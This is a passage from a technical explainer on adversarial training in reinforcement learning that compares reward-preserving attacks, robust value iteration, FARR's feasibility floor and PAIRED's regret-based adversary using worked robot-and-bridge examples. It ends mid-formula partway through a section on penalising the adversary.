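The bridge looks best at first because its reward is only two moves away. The reward at the end of the road takes four rounds to reach the bank. Nothing changes after the fifth round.

Schott and colleagues prove that the method always converges. If two tables of Q-values differ by at most d, one update with any fixed transition probabilities leaves them differing by at most γd, because the tables enter the update only through the discounted value of the next state. The same bound holds when the worst probabilities are chosen separately for each table. The update leaves the correct table unchanged, so comparing any other table with it shows that the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times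 the initial error.

### The version with a preservation fraction

Schott and colleagues extend this method to find reward-preserving attacks. Instead of checking every possible attack, they give each state-action pair its own magnitude η(s, a) and adjust it gradually. The procedure is:

1. Run ordinary value iteration to get Q_nom, and robust value iteration to get Q_worst.
2. Combine them into a threshold for every pair. The thresholds stay fixed from then on.
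3. Set all the current Q-values to zero and all the magnitudes to η_B, the largest allowed.
4. For each pair, compute the worst value the adversary can cause using transition probabilities within distance η(s, a) of the nominal ones.
5. If that value is below the threshold, the attack is too strong, so reduce η(s, a) by a small step β_k. Otherwise increase it by β_k.
6. Move the current Q-value a fraction c_k of the way towards the value from step 4, and begin the next round, k + 1, at step 4.

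The Q-values and the magnitudes depend on each other, so the procedure changes them at different speeds. Schott and colleagues suggest step sizes that are powers of the round number, such as c_k = 1/k^0.6 for the Q-values and β_k = 1/k for the magnitudes. Between rounds 100 and 10,000, c_k falls from about 0.063 to 0.004 and β_k falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, so the ratio of β_k to c_k falls from about 0.16 to 0.025. The magnitudes therefore stay almost constant while the Q-values update, and each adjustment of a magnitude uses Q-values that have nearly settled. Both step sizes shrink enough for the process to settle, but their sums grow without limit, so shrinking steps alone can't stop the process from recovering from a bad starting point.

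Step 5 of the procedure contains an error as printed. Schott and colleagues give the direction of the change as −1 whether or not the attack is too strong. Taken literally, this would shrink every magnitude in every round until the attack disappeared, leaving ordinary value iteration. The direction should evidently be +1 when the attack isn't too strong, since their stated aim is to find the largest magnitudes that respect the limit. An implementation also has to stop magnitudes from falling below zero, where no transition probabilities qualify. This can easily happen because β_k = 1/k makes the first step a full unit.

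Even with these repairs, the convergence guarantee is weaker than for robust value iteration. The effect of the magnitudes on the Q-values is neither linear nor convex, so Schott and colleagues claim only that the process approaches a locally stable solution, which may not be the best one. They also say that these solutions satisfy the reward-preserving constraints, but this is false in the river example.

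At α = 0.5, the procedure adjusts the wind on the bridge until the slip probability is about 15 per cent. Crossing is then worth 0.63, exactly its threshold. Staying put is worth 0.9 times the value of the road, or 0.656, which is below its threshold of 0.733. The procedure then reduces the magnitude for staying put, but this has no effect because the wind acts on the bridge. To satisfy the limit everywhere, the procedure would have to weaken the wind on the bridge, which it does not do because crossing already meets its own threshold.

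The same conflict can arise wherever the action with the best nominal value differs from the one with the best worst-case value. If the value of every action in a state exactly equals its threshold, the agent can still choose only one of them. But the threshold for a move into that state combines the best nominal value with the best worst-case value, which belong to different actions. When the adversary can't affect the move itself, the move's value must therefore fall below its threshold.

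The procedure therefore teaches the robot a different behaviour from the one the definition requires. The road is better than the bridge under the attack the procedure finds whenever α is below about 0.68, as the simple rule predicts, but the bridge is always better under an attack that meets the limit at every pair. The procedure's violation of the limit is useful if the aim is global robustness, but it means that α no longer guarantees what the agent can still achieve.

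A small extension of the example produces both kinds of robustness. Suppose that, once on the bridge, the robot can either walk straight across in one move or creep along a handrail in two. Walking is worth 1 nominally and 0.4 in the worst wind. Creeping is worth 0.9 nominally, because of the delay, but the wind can then cause a slip only 10 per cent of the time, so its worst case is 0.72. Under the attack that the procedure finds, the best behaviour depends on α as follows:

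- Below 0.5, the robot takes the road.
- Between 0.5 and about 0.76, it crosses the bridge but holds the handrail.
- Above about 0.76, it walks straight across, as it would on a calm day.

In the middle range, the robot is locally robust because it keeps its nominal route but changes how it moves along it. The boundaries depend entirely on the example's numbers, but the same trade-off between loss in nominal return and worst-case benefit determines both whether the robot uses the bridge and how it crosses.

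### What happened on the grid

Schott and colleagues tried the extended method on their small grid, where the goal is worth 1 and fatal cells are worth −1. Ordinary robust value iteration had kept the agent away from the goal on this grid. Without an attack, each move has a definite result, but the adversary changes where the agent lands.

The Wasserstein distance measures the size of the adversary's change by how far probability has to move from the intended cell to other cells. The exact worst case is awkward to find because several changes may be equally bad, and the solution can jump between them from one round to the next. A smoothed approximation is therefore used, in which the adversary incurs a penalty for each diversion equal to the squared distance divided by η(s, a).

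This makes the magnitude act more like a penalty on long diversions than a strict boundary. Ignoring the smoothing, suppose the agent is about to enter a cell worth nearly 1, next to a cell worth −1. Pushing it into the bad cell lowers its value by about 2 and carries a penalty of 1/η, so the push benefits the adversary if η is above 0.5. If the bad cell is two cells away, the squared distance is 4 and the push benefits the adversary only if η is above 2. Lowering the magnitude therefore protects the agent from distant hazards first, and from adjacent ones only when η becomes quite small.

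The experiment used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.999. With this discount factor, 100 extra moves reduce the value of reaching the goal by only about 10 per cent, so the agent loses little by taking a long detour. But a discount factor this high also slows computation. Grand-Clément notes that the work most algorithms need grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 1,000 here. For example, the error bound for robust value iteration takes about 2,300 rounds to fall by a factor of ten.

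With the preservation fraction set to α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal, even though the worst case still has 70 per cent of the weight in each threshold. This fits the idea that a per-state limit can make a task worth attempting when an unrestricted adversary would make it too dangerous.

However, reaching the goal is fairly weak evidence for the method. An agent trained with no attack also reaches it, and so would one trained with the misprinted update, whose magnitudes all shrink to zero. The comparison also omits robust value iteration with a smaller radius, which might have got the agent to the goal without any per-state adjustment.

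## How can a learning system set the attack's strength at each state?

On the grid, Schott and colleagues could compute the thresholds because they knew every transition probability and could store a value for every cell. Neither is possible for a simulated robot with continuous sensor readings, so its trainer has to estimate Q-values from experience. This is hard because each of the three Q-values in the limit's definition belongs to a different best policy. To check a single attack exactly, the trainer would have to train a new agent against it until the agent could not improve further, and the adversary needs a new check at every step.

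Finding the worst case is difficult. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) presents a method that trains an agent for the worst setting of an uncertain environment parameter. The paper describes the exact problem as intractable in general because, with deep networks, the return can vary so irregularly with the parameter that no search is guaranteed to find the lowest point. The method therefore searches for the worst setting using a critic's estimates instead of true returns, and it maintains several candidate settings to make the result more stable.

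Memory also matters in observation attacks. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, returned to the three-state task in which false readings can make an agent choose the wrong action every time. They proved that, even with memory, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. They also built the first algorithm that approximates the best play of agent and adversary from a given start when both have memory. On randomly generated games, it took an average of 1.5 seconds to solve six-step games and 52 seconds to solve eight-step games, and a ten-step game took about 37 minutes. These games are much shorter than an episode of HalfCheetah, which normally lasts 1,000 steps.

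Leaving memory out of the analysis can underestimate or overestimate the agent's return. In a 12-step stretch of the Atari game Freeway, Kaplowitz and colleagues found that the return was 0.82 when both the agent and the attacker had memory and 0.76 when neither did. In a small game they designed, giving both memory lowered the return from 0.25 to 0.

Schott and colleagues avoid these computations by estimating how much return the reference policy, their slowly updated copy of the agent, would still collect. For observation attacks, training repeats this cycle:

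1. At each step, estimate the largest magnitude that leaves the reference policy enough return from the current state.
2. Draw a magnitude at random, usually well below that limit, and perturb the agent's reading.
3. Let the agent act, and store what happened.
4. After a batch of steps, improve the agent with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Update the critics that estimate the returns, and move the reference policy a little towards the agent.

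### Direction and magnitude

An observation attack replaces the true observation x with x + ηA, where the direction A has length 1. Any existing attack can supply A, so only the magnitude η remains to be chosen in each state.

In Schott and colleagues' main experiments, the adversary finds the direction using two networks, one that turns a reading into an action and one that scores that action in the true state. It shifts the reading in the direction that lowers the score fastest, which takes only one gradient calculation per step. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes, so a large shift in that direction may not be the most harmful shift of that size.

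### The return of a reference policy

It is much easier to evaluate a fixed policy than to find the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the value of a fixed policy under its own strongest observation attack can be found by repeating one update for every state s:

V(s) ← min over x in B(s) of [ expected value, when the policy acts on x, of r + γ × V(next state) ]

B(s) is the set of readings the adversary may show in state s. The updates converge as in robust value iteration, but without searching over policies.

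Schott and colleagues don't run this update, but they rely on the same simplification. They use three returns of the reference policy, all with attacks in the chosen direction:

- C(s, 0) is its return with no attack at any step.
- C(s, η_B) is its return with the largest magnitude at every step.
- D(s, η) is its return with magnitude η now and reward-preserving attacks at all later steps.

A magnitude η passes in state s if

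D(s, η) ≥ (1 − α) × C(s, η_B) + α × C(s, 0)

C(s, η_B) replaces the worst-case value, although an adversary with a better direction might do more damage.

After each cycle, the weights of the reference network move a small fraction τ of the way towards the agent's weights. If τ were 0.01 and the agent stopped changing, half of the difference would remain after 69 cycles. This lag keeps the returns from changing faster than the critics can learn them.

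The limit does not protect an agent that has not yet learned anything. If the reference policy never moves the robot off the near bank, its return is zero with or without an attack, so the gap is also zero and the limit allows every magnitude. An agent learning from scratch could face attacks of up to full strength before it had ever reached the far bank. Schott and colleagues start from an agent that has already learned the task without attacks, which avoids this problem.

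### Looser or stricter than the definition?

Schott and colleagues state that the reference policy can only enlarge the set of permitted attacks. In the first version of their paper, they then call the approximation more conservative, which is inconsistent with that claim because a larger set lets the adversary do more harm. In the second version they call it less conservative, but neither description holds in general.

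In the bridge example, the reference policy does enlarge the set. Suppose the reference policy always crosses, the wind can cause a slip with probability up to 30 per cent, and α is 0.5. If the robot waits one step on the bank and then crosses, its return is 0.81 in calm weather and 0.324 in the worst wind. The threshold for waiting is therefore 0.567. A slip probability of 15 per cent just meets this threshold, and also the one for stepping onto the bridge. The exact definition allows only 4.75 per cent, because the best policy can take the road instead.

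The three-state task gives the opposite result. The attack there meets the exact definition at every α, because an agent that knew the rule behind the false readings could still collect the full 100. But a reference policy that learned the task without attacks collects nothing under this attack. The threshold is 100α, so the attack fails the test based on that policy at every α above zero.

A reference policy never collects more than the best policy would, so using one can lower both the return under attack and the thresholds. The set grows when the threshold falls further than the return under attack and shrinks when it falls less, so with fixed thresholds the set could only shrink.

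Schott and colleagues expect the approximation to approach the exact limit as the agent improves and the reference policy follows it. The two can still differ after perfect training, because one policy is used in place of three, and no single route is best in both calm and windy weather. Once the reference policy chooses the road, its gap on the near bank is zero, and the limit on observation attacks there disappears.

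### Two critics

A network called the dynamic critic estimates D. It takes the state and the magnitude as inputs, so the adversary can compare many magnitudes in a state without trying any of them there.

Another network, the static critic, estimates C and supplies the two returns in the threshold. It also takes a magnitude as input, but it assumes that the same magnitude applies at every later step. The two critics learn from the same stored transitions. After a step with magnitude η, reward r and next state s′, each estimate moves towards its own target:

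- D(s, η) moves towards r + γ × (average of D(s′, η′) over the magnitudes η′ that the adversary might draw next)
- C(s, η) moves towards r + γ × C(s′, η).

Slow copies of the two networks supply the values on the right, for the same reason that the reference policy lags behind the agent.

The static critic accepts any magnitude, so it can learn from every stored step and estimate the values at zero and η_B, the only two magnitudes the threshold uses. Training it only on steps with exactly those magnitudes would leave little data. Under the sampling rule described below, the adversary uses η_B in 1 per cent of steps if the limit is η_B, and in 0.01 per cent if the limit is half that. It practically never draws exactly zero.

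The estimate at η_B is probably the less reliable of the two. It describes an unbroken series of full-strength attacks, which the adversary almost never carries out in training. Such a series may lead to states that are rare in the stored data, like a runner lying on its back. An error in this estimate shifts the threshold by 1 − α times its size, so it matters most when α is low.

### Choosing a limit and drawing a magnitude

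The adversary tests 40 candidate magnitudes to find the limit in a state. The first is η_B, and each later one is 0.75 times the one before. With η_B at 0.5, the value Schott and colleagues used, the list begins 0.5, 0.375, 0.281, 0.211 and ends below 0.00001. Only nine candidates exceed a tenth of η_B, so the list is closely spaced for weak attacks and widely spaced for strong ones. Rounding down to the nearest candidate can put the chosen magnitude up to a quarter below the true limit.

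Schott and colleagues describe two rules for this choice. The rule in their text takes the highest candidate that passes, and the rule in their algorithm takes the passing candidate with the lowest predicted return. The two agree if the return falls steadily as the magnitude rises, but a long step along a gradient can overshoot the most harmful reading. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the critic predicts 65 at magnitude 0.21, 55 at 0.28, 62 at 0.375 and 50 at 0.5. The text's rule chooses 0.375, even though 0.28 fails. The algorithm's rule also chooses 0.375 if no smaller passing candidate has a predicted return below 62. The theoretical part of the paper is stricter and requires every magnitude up to the limit to pass, which would give 0.21.

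The adversary doesn't apply the limit directly. If it did, the critics would see only a narrow band of magnitudes in each state and would have no basis for judging the rest. It instead draws from an exponential distribution, in which small magnitudes are the most likely and large ones become steadily rarer. Write η* for the selected limit. With a tail probability of 0.01, the chance of drawing a magnitude above m is

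0.01^(m/η*)

With m set to η*, 99 per cent of draws respect the limit, provided that every strength below it passes. The first version of the paper clips any draw above η_B to η_B, which is usually larger than the selected limit, so the agent occasionally faces an attack stronger than the limit allows. These excesses are mostly small. Before clipping, draws above the limit exceed it by 22 per cent on average.

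### How strong is the attack on average?

Most draws are far below the limit. An exponential distribution with this tail has a mean of η*/ln 100, or about 22 per cent of the limit, and a median of about 15 per cent.

At α = 0, every magnitude is allowed, so the limit is η_B at every state. After clipping, the average magnitude is 21.5 per cent of η_B, and the adversary uses its full strength in one step out of a hundred. A worst-case attack along the same direction could use full strength in every step, and an adversary that draws uniformly between zero and η_B averages 50 per cent. Training at α = 0 is therefore much gentler than worst-case training, and a reward-preserving adversary is weaker on average than a uniform one at every α.

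Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling is more conservative than using the limit directly, and suggest lowering α to compensate. Lowering α works only until the limit reaches η_B.

Suppose a robot arm sorts objects and earns a reward of up to 1 per step. A perturbation of magnitude η reduces that step's reward by a fraction η/η_B and has no later effect. With γ = 0.99, the arm's return is 100 without an attack and 0 under constant attack at η_B. If the limit is η_B in every state, the random draws reduce its reward by 21.5 per cent on average, leaving a return of 78.5.

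When η_B is tested at a single step, the arm loses that step's reward, but the later attacks are random draws again, so D(s, η_B) is 0.99 × 78.5, or 77.7. This value passes the test at every α up to about 0.78. Within that range, changing α has no effect on the attack, and an engineer who asks for half of the gap to be preserved gets 78.5 per cent.

The range depends on how quickly harm grows with the perturbation's magnitude. If a perturbation a fifth as large as η_B removes the step's entire reward, the random draws leave a return of about 35, and α has no effect below about 0.34.

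The limit does matter at higher values of α. With α = 0.9, the threshold for the arm is 90. If later attacks leave a return of at least 90.9 from the next step, the adversary may use η_B now. If they leave less than 89.9, even a magnitude of zero fails, because the arm can earn only 1 in the current step. The return therefore settles near 90, close to the target set by α. But an error of about 1 per cent in the critics' estimates can change the selected limit from the maximum to nothing. An implementation also needs a rule for states where no candidate passes, such as using the smallest one.

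An attack's effect is easier for the critic to estimate when the robot is on a narrow bridge, because one strong perturbation there can eliminate all of the robot's future return. The method should therefore separate strong from weak attacks most reliably in tasks where a single mistake has lasting consequences.

### Learning from the agent's own experience

The critics estimate returns for the reference policy, but the current agent collects the data. As the agent improves, it reaches states that the reference policy rarely visited, and the critics may be badly wrong there. Schott and colleagues warn that the attack can then shrink to nothing or jump to η_B at every step. If the attack vanishes, the agent may forget how to resist attacks, and if it stays at η_B, the agent may forget the task. They therefore keep training the critics on the agent's recent experience, which would be necessary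 even if the reference policy never changed.

This requires a correction for the difference between the two policies. If the agent chose an action with probability 0.5 after seeing a perturbed reading, and the reference policy would have chosen it with probability 0.25, the update is weighted by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The weight is above 1 if the reference policy was more likely than the agent to choose the action. With enough data, these importance weights give the average result that the reference policy would have obtained. They are essential in an observation attack because the adversary acts before the agent decides, so the adversary's critics don't take the agent's action as an input.

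The magnitude at the next step also needs a correction, because the adversary chose the stored magnitude with older critics and may choose differently now. The dynamic critic's target therefore uses the current sampling distribution at the next state. Schott and colleagues report that using the stored magnitudes instead made the choice of magnitude overconfident. They average over the whole distribution, using the 40 candidates as a grid for numerical integration and adding the probability that clipping places at η_B, which gives a steadier target than a single random draw.

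The learning system can't update the stored direction at the current step in this way, because the recorded reward and next state depend on it. If the reference policy has changed since that step was recorded, the adversary might now push the reading in a different direction. Updating the reference policy slowly and favoring recent data keeps this mismatch small.

### The version for dynamics attacks

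When the adversary attacks the dynamics, the agent sees the true state and acts first. The adversary then chooses the attack's magnitude for that state and action. Both critics therefore take the action as an input, and their targets use a next action drawn from the reference policy.

The attack's direction can be a list of plus and minus signs that raise or lower each physical parameter in a simulator, or a probability distribution over next states. With a distribution, the adversary multiplies it by the magnitude η, adds the result to the nominal distribution, and rescales the total to 1. The adversary's share is then η/(1 + η), so a magnitude of 0.5 replaces a third of the nominal probability and a magnitude of 1 replaces half.

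Schott and colleagues keep the importance weights in this version, although the targets don't strictly need them. Once the critic is given the agent's action, the reward and next state no longer depend on how likely the agent was to choose it. The weights only make the network fit the reference policy's usual actions more closely than its rare ones. This could be a drawback when the agent tries a new route, because the adversary then needs good estimates for those rare actions. The first version of the paper leaves experiments with this variant to future work.

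## Could a fixed minimum return, or regret, do the job instead?

Schott and colleagues' method needs a new estimate of the achievable return at every step. A simpler approach is to set one minimum return for the whole episode and bar the adversary from any environment in which no policy could earn it. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) proposed this method, called FARR, more than three years before the reward-preserving attack.

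In FARR, the adversary chooses a setting θ before each episode, such as the position of an obstacle or the typical strength of the wind. The agent can't see θ. A setting is λ-feasible if

expected return of the best policy for θ ≥ λ

The floor λ is in the same units as the reward. Lanier and colleagues suggest setting it to the lowest average return an ideal agent would get in deployment. For example, a warehouse robot that will always have some route to its shelf doesn't need to train with every corridor blocked.

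Nobody knows in advance which settings are feasible, so FARR lets the adversary choose any setting and changes the payoffs:

- if θ is feasible, the agent's payoff is its usual return
- if θ is infeasible, the agent's payoff is a large constant C.

The game is zero-sum, so when the agent receives C, the adversary loses C. If C is larger than any return the agent could earn, every infeasible setting is worse for the adversary than every feasible one, whatever the agent does. Lanier and colleagues use this to prove that any Nash equilibrium of the penalised game, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own, is also an equilibrium of the game with only feasible settings. The proof requires that at least one feasible setting exists.

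### The three cabinets

Lanier and colleagues illustrate the penalty with a robot that has to fetch a bowl. The adversary puts the bowl in the left cabinet, which is easy to reach, the middle one, which is harder, or the right one, which is locked. The robot can't see the bowl and has to decide whether to try, and a failed try costs it something. The floor is λ = 1. Suppose the payoffs to the robot are as follows, with C = 50:

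| Where the bowl is | Robot tries | Robot doesn't try | Payoffs in FARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 | unchanged |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | unchanged |
| Right (locked) | −1 | 0 | 50 either way |

Without the penalty, the adversary can always use the locked cabinet, so the robot's best response is not to try. It then fails in deployment too, even if the bowl is always within reach there. With the penalty, the adversary's best choice is the middle cabinet, so the robot always tries and earns 1.

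### Solving the game with growing populations

In larger games, neither side can list all its strategies. Lanier and colleagues used a variation of Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method that solves a small version of the game and keeps adding strategies to it. Each round has four steps:

1. Fill in a table with the payoff for every agent policy in every setting collected so far.
2. Solve the game in this table, which gives a probability for each policy and each setting.
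3. Train a new agent policy against the adversary's current mix of settings.
4. Add three settings chosen at random, and train a separate evaluator policy on each one. If the evaluator earns less than λ, treat the setting as infeasible and enter C in the table.

The penalty appears only in the table. The agent can't influence C, so it trains on its ordinary rewards.

The outcome is a mix of policies, and the agent draws one at the start of each episode. The random draw matters when the setting is hidden. For example, if a robot always searched a room in the same order, the adversary would put the object in the place it searched last.

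The adversary relies on random draws, so it never learns to find difficult settings. Lanier and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it gets worse as the number of adjustable parameters grows. If one setting in a thousand is both hard and feasible, finding one takes over 300 rounds on average at three draws per round, and each draw requires training another evaluator.

### What the experiments found

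Lanier and colleagues compared FARR with three other ways of choosing settings. Minimax minimises the agent's return without limit, domain randomisation draws settings uniformly at random, and regret maximises the agent's shortfall from the achievable return. They scored each agent by its lowest average return across the feasible settings.

In their Lava World, a small platform stands in lava on a 5 × 5 grid, and the adversary hides a goal in one of the cells. The agent loses 1 for each step before it reaches the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it enters lava, it loses 15 and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. With λ = −10, the feasible goals are those on the platform.

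The minimax adversary always put the goal in the lava, so the agent learned to jump in immediately, which loses about 15 points, while a hopeless search loses 20. Domain randomisation produced the same behaviour because most of the possible goals were in the lava. The regret adversary used mostly platform goals but not the hardest mix of them, so its agent was still weaker in the worst case than FARR's. The results also depended on PSRO. When the agent, adversary and evaluator trained together continuously instead, both FARR and regret cycled, and their worst-case scores never rose above −9.

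The other tests used three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D. A random horizontal force of up to 100 units pushed the robot's torso at every step. The adversary set two parameters of the force's distribution, which could range from mostly weak pushes to an almost constant push at full strength. Lanier and colleagues used floors of −1,000, 0 and 1,000 for HalfCheetah, and 200, 400 and 600 for the other two.

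To find out which settings were feasible, the FARR study trained seven policies on each of 121 settings. This took 847 training runs per robot, or about 5.9 billion simulated steps for HalfCheetah alone. FARR trained agents with strong worst-case returns at every floor, while minimax consistently chose settings too hard for the agent to learn anything. At the highest floor, where only the milder settings count as feasible, regret also worked well on HalfCheetah and Hopper, as did domain randomisation on Hopper.

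These results show that FARR works as designed. They are weaker evidence that it trains better agents in general, because the score counts only settings above λ, and only FARR used λ in training.

### An adversary that maximises regret

Regret needs no floor. It is defined for each setting as

regret = achievable return − the agent's return

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to maximise an agent's regret. If the adversary walls off the goal of a maze, no policy can reach it, so the agent's regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing. It gains more from a maze that the agent fails but another policy could solve.

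Their method, PAIRED, estimates the achievable return with a second agent, the antagonist. Both agents try each maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the first agent's average return. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this estimate, and the first agent trains to reduce it. If faster solutions earn more, the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes, so the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the first agent can't yet solve. As the first agent improves, the mazes get harder.

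Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, minimax agents in 10 per cent and domain-randomised agents in none. On another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent and the others in none.

Regret can also limit an attack that changes at every step. In a test on Hopper, the adversary applied extra torque to the joints, and the adversary's maximum strength rose over 300 rounds of training until it matched the agent's. A minimax adversary then drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable.

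However, an impossible task has zero regret only if every policy does equally badly in it. This isn't true of the locked cabinet, where trying earns −1 and not trying earns 0. Trying there has a regret of 1, while not trying when the bowl is on the left has a regret of 2. To minimise its largest expected regret, the robot tries two-thirds of the time. The adversary uses the locked cabinet two-thirds of the time and the left cabinet otherwise, so it never uses the middle one, which is the hardest feasible task. The robot then earns only 0.67 on average when the bowl is in the middle, compared with 1 under FARR. Lava World has the same problem, because an agent that searches in vain for a goal in the lava does worse than one that jumps in.

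Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret gives a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if two conditions hold. One policy must be able to succeed in all the solvable settings, and the difference between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread among successes or among failures. In the cabinet example, successes earn 1 to 2 and failures earn −1 to 0. The difference and both spreads are 1, so the second condition narrowly fails. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still relies on this guarantee, with the same kind of condition on the rewards.

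### Estimating what is achievable

Both FARR and regret depend on the achievable return, which is usually unknown. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes. One averages the amounts by which results exceed the critic's predictions, and the other uses the agent's highest return so far in that setting. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge, partly because it can direct training towards tasks where the agent does badly by chance.

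This can happen at the robot's bridge. Suppose the road is closed and the wind makes the robot fall half the time. Crossing earns 0.9 or −0.9 with equal probability, so the average is zero and no policy can do better. If PAIRED's antagonist makes four attempts, it has a 94 per cent chance of getting across at least once. Its best return averages 0.79, so the adversary is rewarded for an estimated regret of 0.79 although the true regret is zero.

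Tasks that are feasible but very hard cause the opposite error. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that both of PAIRED's agents may fail such a task at first. The estimated regret is then zero, just as for an impossible task, so the adversary has no reason to choose it. FARR similarly labels a hard task infeasible if an evaluator can't learn it from scratch, and penalises the adversary for using it, even if an agent could have learned it by practising on easier versions first.

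The alternative from So and colleagues is for tasks where the agent only has to stay safe, such as driving without a collision. They assume that the same actions always have the same results. One safe run then proves that a setting is feasible, but a crash doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because a better policy might have avoided the crash. They train a classifier on the proven settings and the agent's recent runs. The agent spends 88 per cent of training episodes on settings that the classifier doesn't yet label as feasible. Another 10 per cent use settings that some earlier policy survived but that are difficult for the current one, and the rest use randomly drawn settings.

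One of their test tasks shows why random draws are not enough. The task is easy in 90 per cent of draws, impossible in 9.99 per cent, and hard but feasible in 0.01 per cent. The agent therefore encounters about a thousand impossible cases for each hard one it could learn from.

Across the simulated tasks, the new method solved over 50 per cent more of the hard settings than the best existing method, and outperformed PAIRED and FARR. A version of minimax came second on hard settings in three of five environments, but it failed in more easy settings than any other method. This suggests that impossible tasks don't always stop an agent from learning hard ones, but can make it worse at easy ones.

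The comparison may be unfair to FARR. Each evaluator in the study by So and colleagues had 50,000 training steps, whereas Lanier and colleagues allowed 6 to 7 million on their MuJoCo tasks. If both papers count steps in the same way, the evaluators had less than 1 per cent of the original training. The new method also depends on repeatable results. If a robot falls off a bridge 30 per cent of the time, one safe crossing doesn't prove that it can cross reliably.

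### Four rules, four different tasks

Suppose the adversary can choose from five wind strengths. An agent partway through training has the following returns:

| Wind | Achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Light | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Moderate | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Strong | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Gale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

- Minimax chooses the gale, where the agent earns least. This rule is still in use: *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) sets the adversary's reward to the negative of the agent's.
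- Regret chooses the light wind, where the agent has most to gain from learning.
- A floor of 40 rules out the gale, so the adversary chooses the strong wind.
- A preservation fraction of α = 0.5 requires an achievable return of at least 50. This rules out the strong wind as well, so the adversary chooses the moderate one.

A floor of 50 would also have led to the moderate wind. From any one starting point, a preservation fraction is equivalent to some floor, so the two rules differ only when the situation changes.

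Agents can also learn different behaviour under the two rules. In the earlier choice between two routes, the risky route had a return of 10 in calm conditions and 0 in the worst case, and the safe route had returns of 8 and 5. The highest achievable return in the worst case is therefore 5. If λ is 5 or less, the adversary is allowed to use the worst case, so the agent learns the safe route. If λ is slightly above 5, only calm conditions count as feasible, so the agent learns the risky route.

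With regret, both sides mix their choices. The adversary chooses calm conditions 5/7 of the time, which makes the average returns of the two routes equal, and the agent takes the safe route 5/7 of the time. With a preservation fraction, 5/7 was also the value of α at which the two routes had equal thresholds. A regret adversary therefore finds this balance point by itself, while Schott and colleagues leave the engineer to decide whether to set α above or below it.

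### A floor for the episode or a share at every state?

Schott and colleagues didn't compare their attack with one that uses a fixed minimum return or regret, so the argument for preserving a fraction of the achievable return at every state is based on reasoning about how the rules work.

A floor for the whole episode doesn't control where the damage falls, which is its main weakness. Suppose a robot earns 60 from deliveries by road and then another 40 for crossing a bridge, and the adversary could reduce either amount to zero. With a floor of λ = 60, the adversary can make the bridge impassable because the road alone meets the floor, so the robot never learns to cross. With a fraction of α = 0.6, the threshold at the start is also 60, but when the robot reaches the bridge, it must still be able to earn 24 of the remaining 40.

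Applying the same floor in every state wouldn't help. Only 40 is left to earn at the bridge even in calm weather, so a floor of 60 would rule out every attack there. The floor would have to fall as the robot collected its rewards. The preservation fraction adjusts automatically, but it requires three estimated returns in every state.

A floor needs less information than regret because the evaluator only has to show whether the achievable return is above or below λ, so an error matters only near that boundary. With regret, an error of any size can change which setting looks best to the adversary. But to set a floor, someone has to know what return is reasonable, and this differs between tasks, as the floors for HalfCheetah and Hopper show. Lanier and colleagues recommend FARR mainly for tasks whose requirements determine λ. They say that if λ is unknown and there are only a few parameters,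 adjusting the adversary's limits by hand may be simpler.

A known λ has a practical meaning that α lacks. Suppose the nominal return is 100, the worst case is 0, and a delivery counts as complete only if the return is at least 80. With α = 0.5, the adversary may choose a setting where even the best policy earns 50 and never completes a delivery. A floor of 80 excludes that setting. Unlike the gap-based threshold, the floor also doesn't depend on the uncertainty set.

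But even FARR's floor doesn't guarantee that the agent can earn λ in training. Suppose a bowl is in one of two unlocked cabinets, finding it earns 10, and the robot may open only one. Each location is feasible at λ = 10, because a policy adapted to that location would open the right cabinet. But if the adversary chooses the location by coin toss, no policy can earn more than 5 on average. FARR tests each location separately, as if the agent knew which one it faced. The reward-preserving definition applies to the attack as a whole, so a policy can be adapted to the odds but not to the result of the toss, and the achievable return is correctly 5.

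## Do limits on the size, timing or speed of perturbations keep tasks solvable?

Floors, regret and the preservation fraction all depend on the achievable return, which takes a lot of computation to estimate. Simpler rules avoid this estimate by limiting the size, timing or speed of perturbations.

One task can test all of these rules. Suppose a robot drives along an open road to a bridge it must cross. On the road, the wind pushes the robot onto the grass but barely reduces its return. On the bridge, the wind makes it fall with a probability p of up to 60 per cent. Stepping onto the bridge is worth 0.9 × (1 − 2p), as before, so crossing is pointless once p passes 50 per cent. A good rule would weaken the wind on the bridge and leave it strong on the road.

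### Paying the adversary to hold back

In a zero-sum game, the adversary pays nothing for using its full strength, so it nearly always does. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, saw three kinds of failure when they trained a simulated car this way. The car became too cautious, or never recovered from its early failures, or adapted to maximum disturbances and coped badly with others. They therefore changed the adversary's reward to

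adversary's reward = −(agent's reward) + r_c

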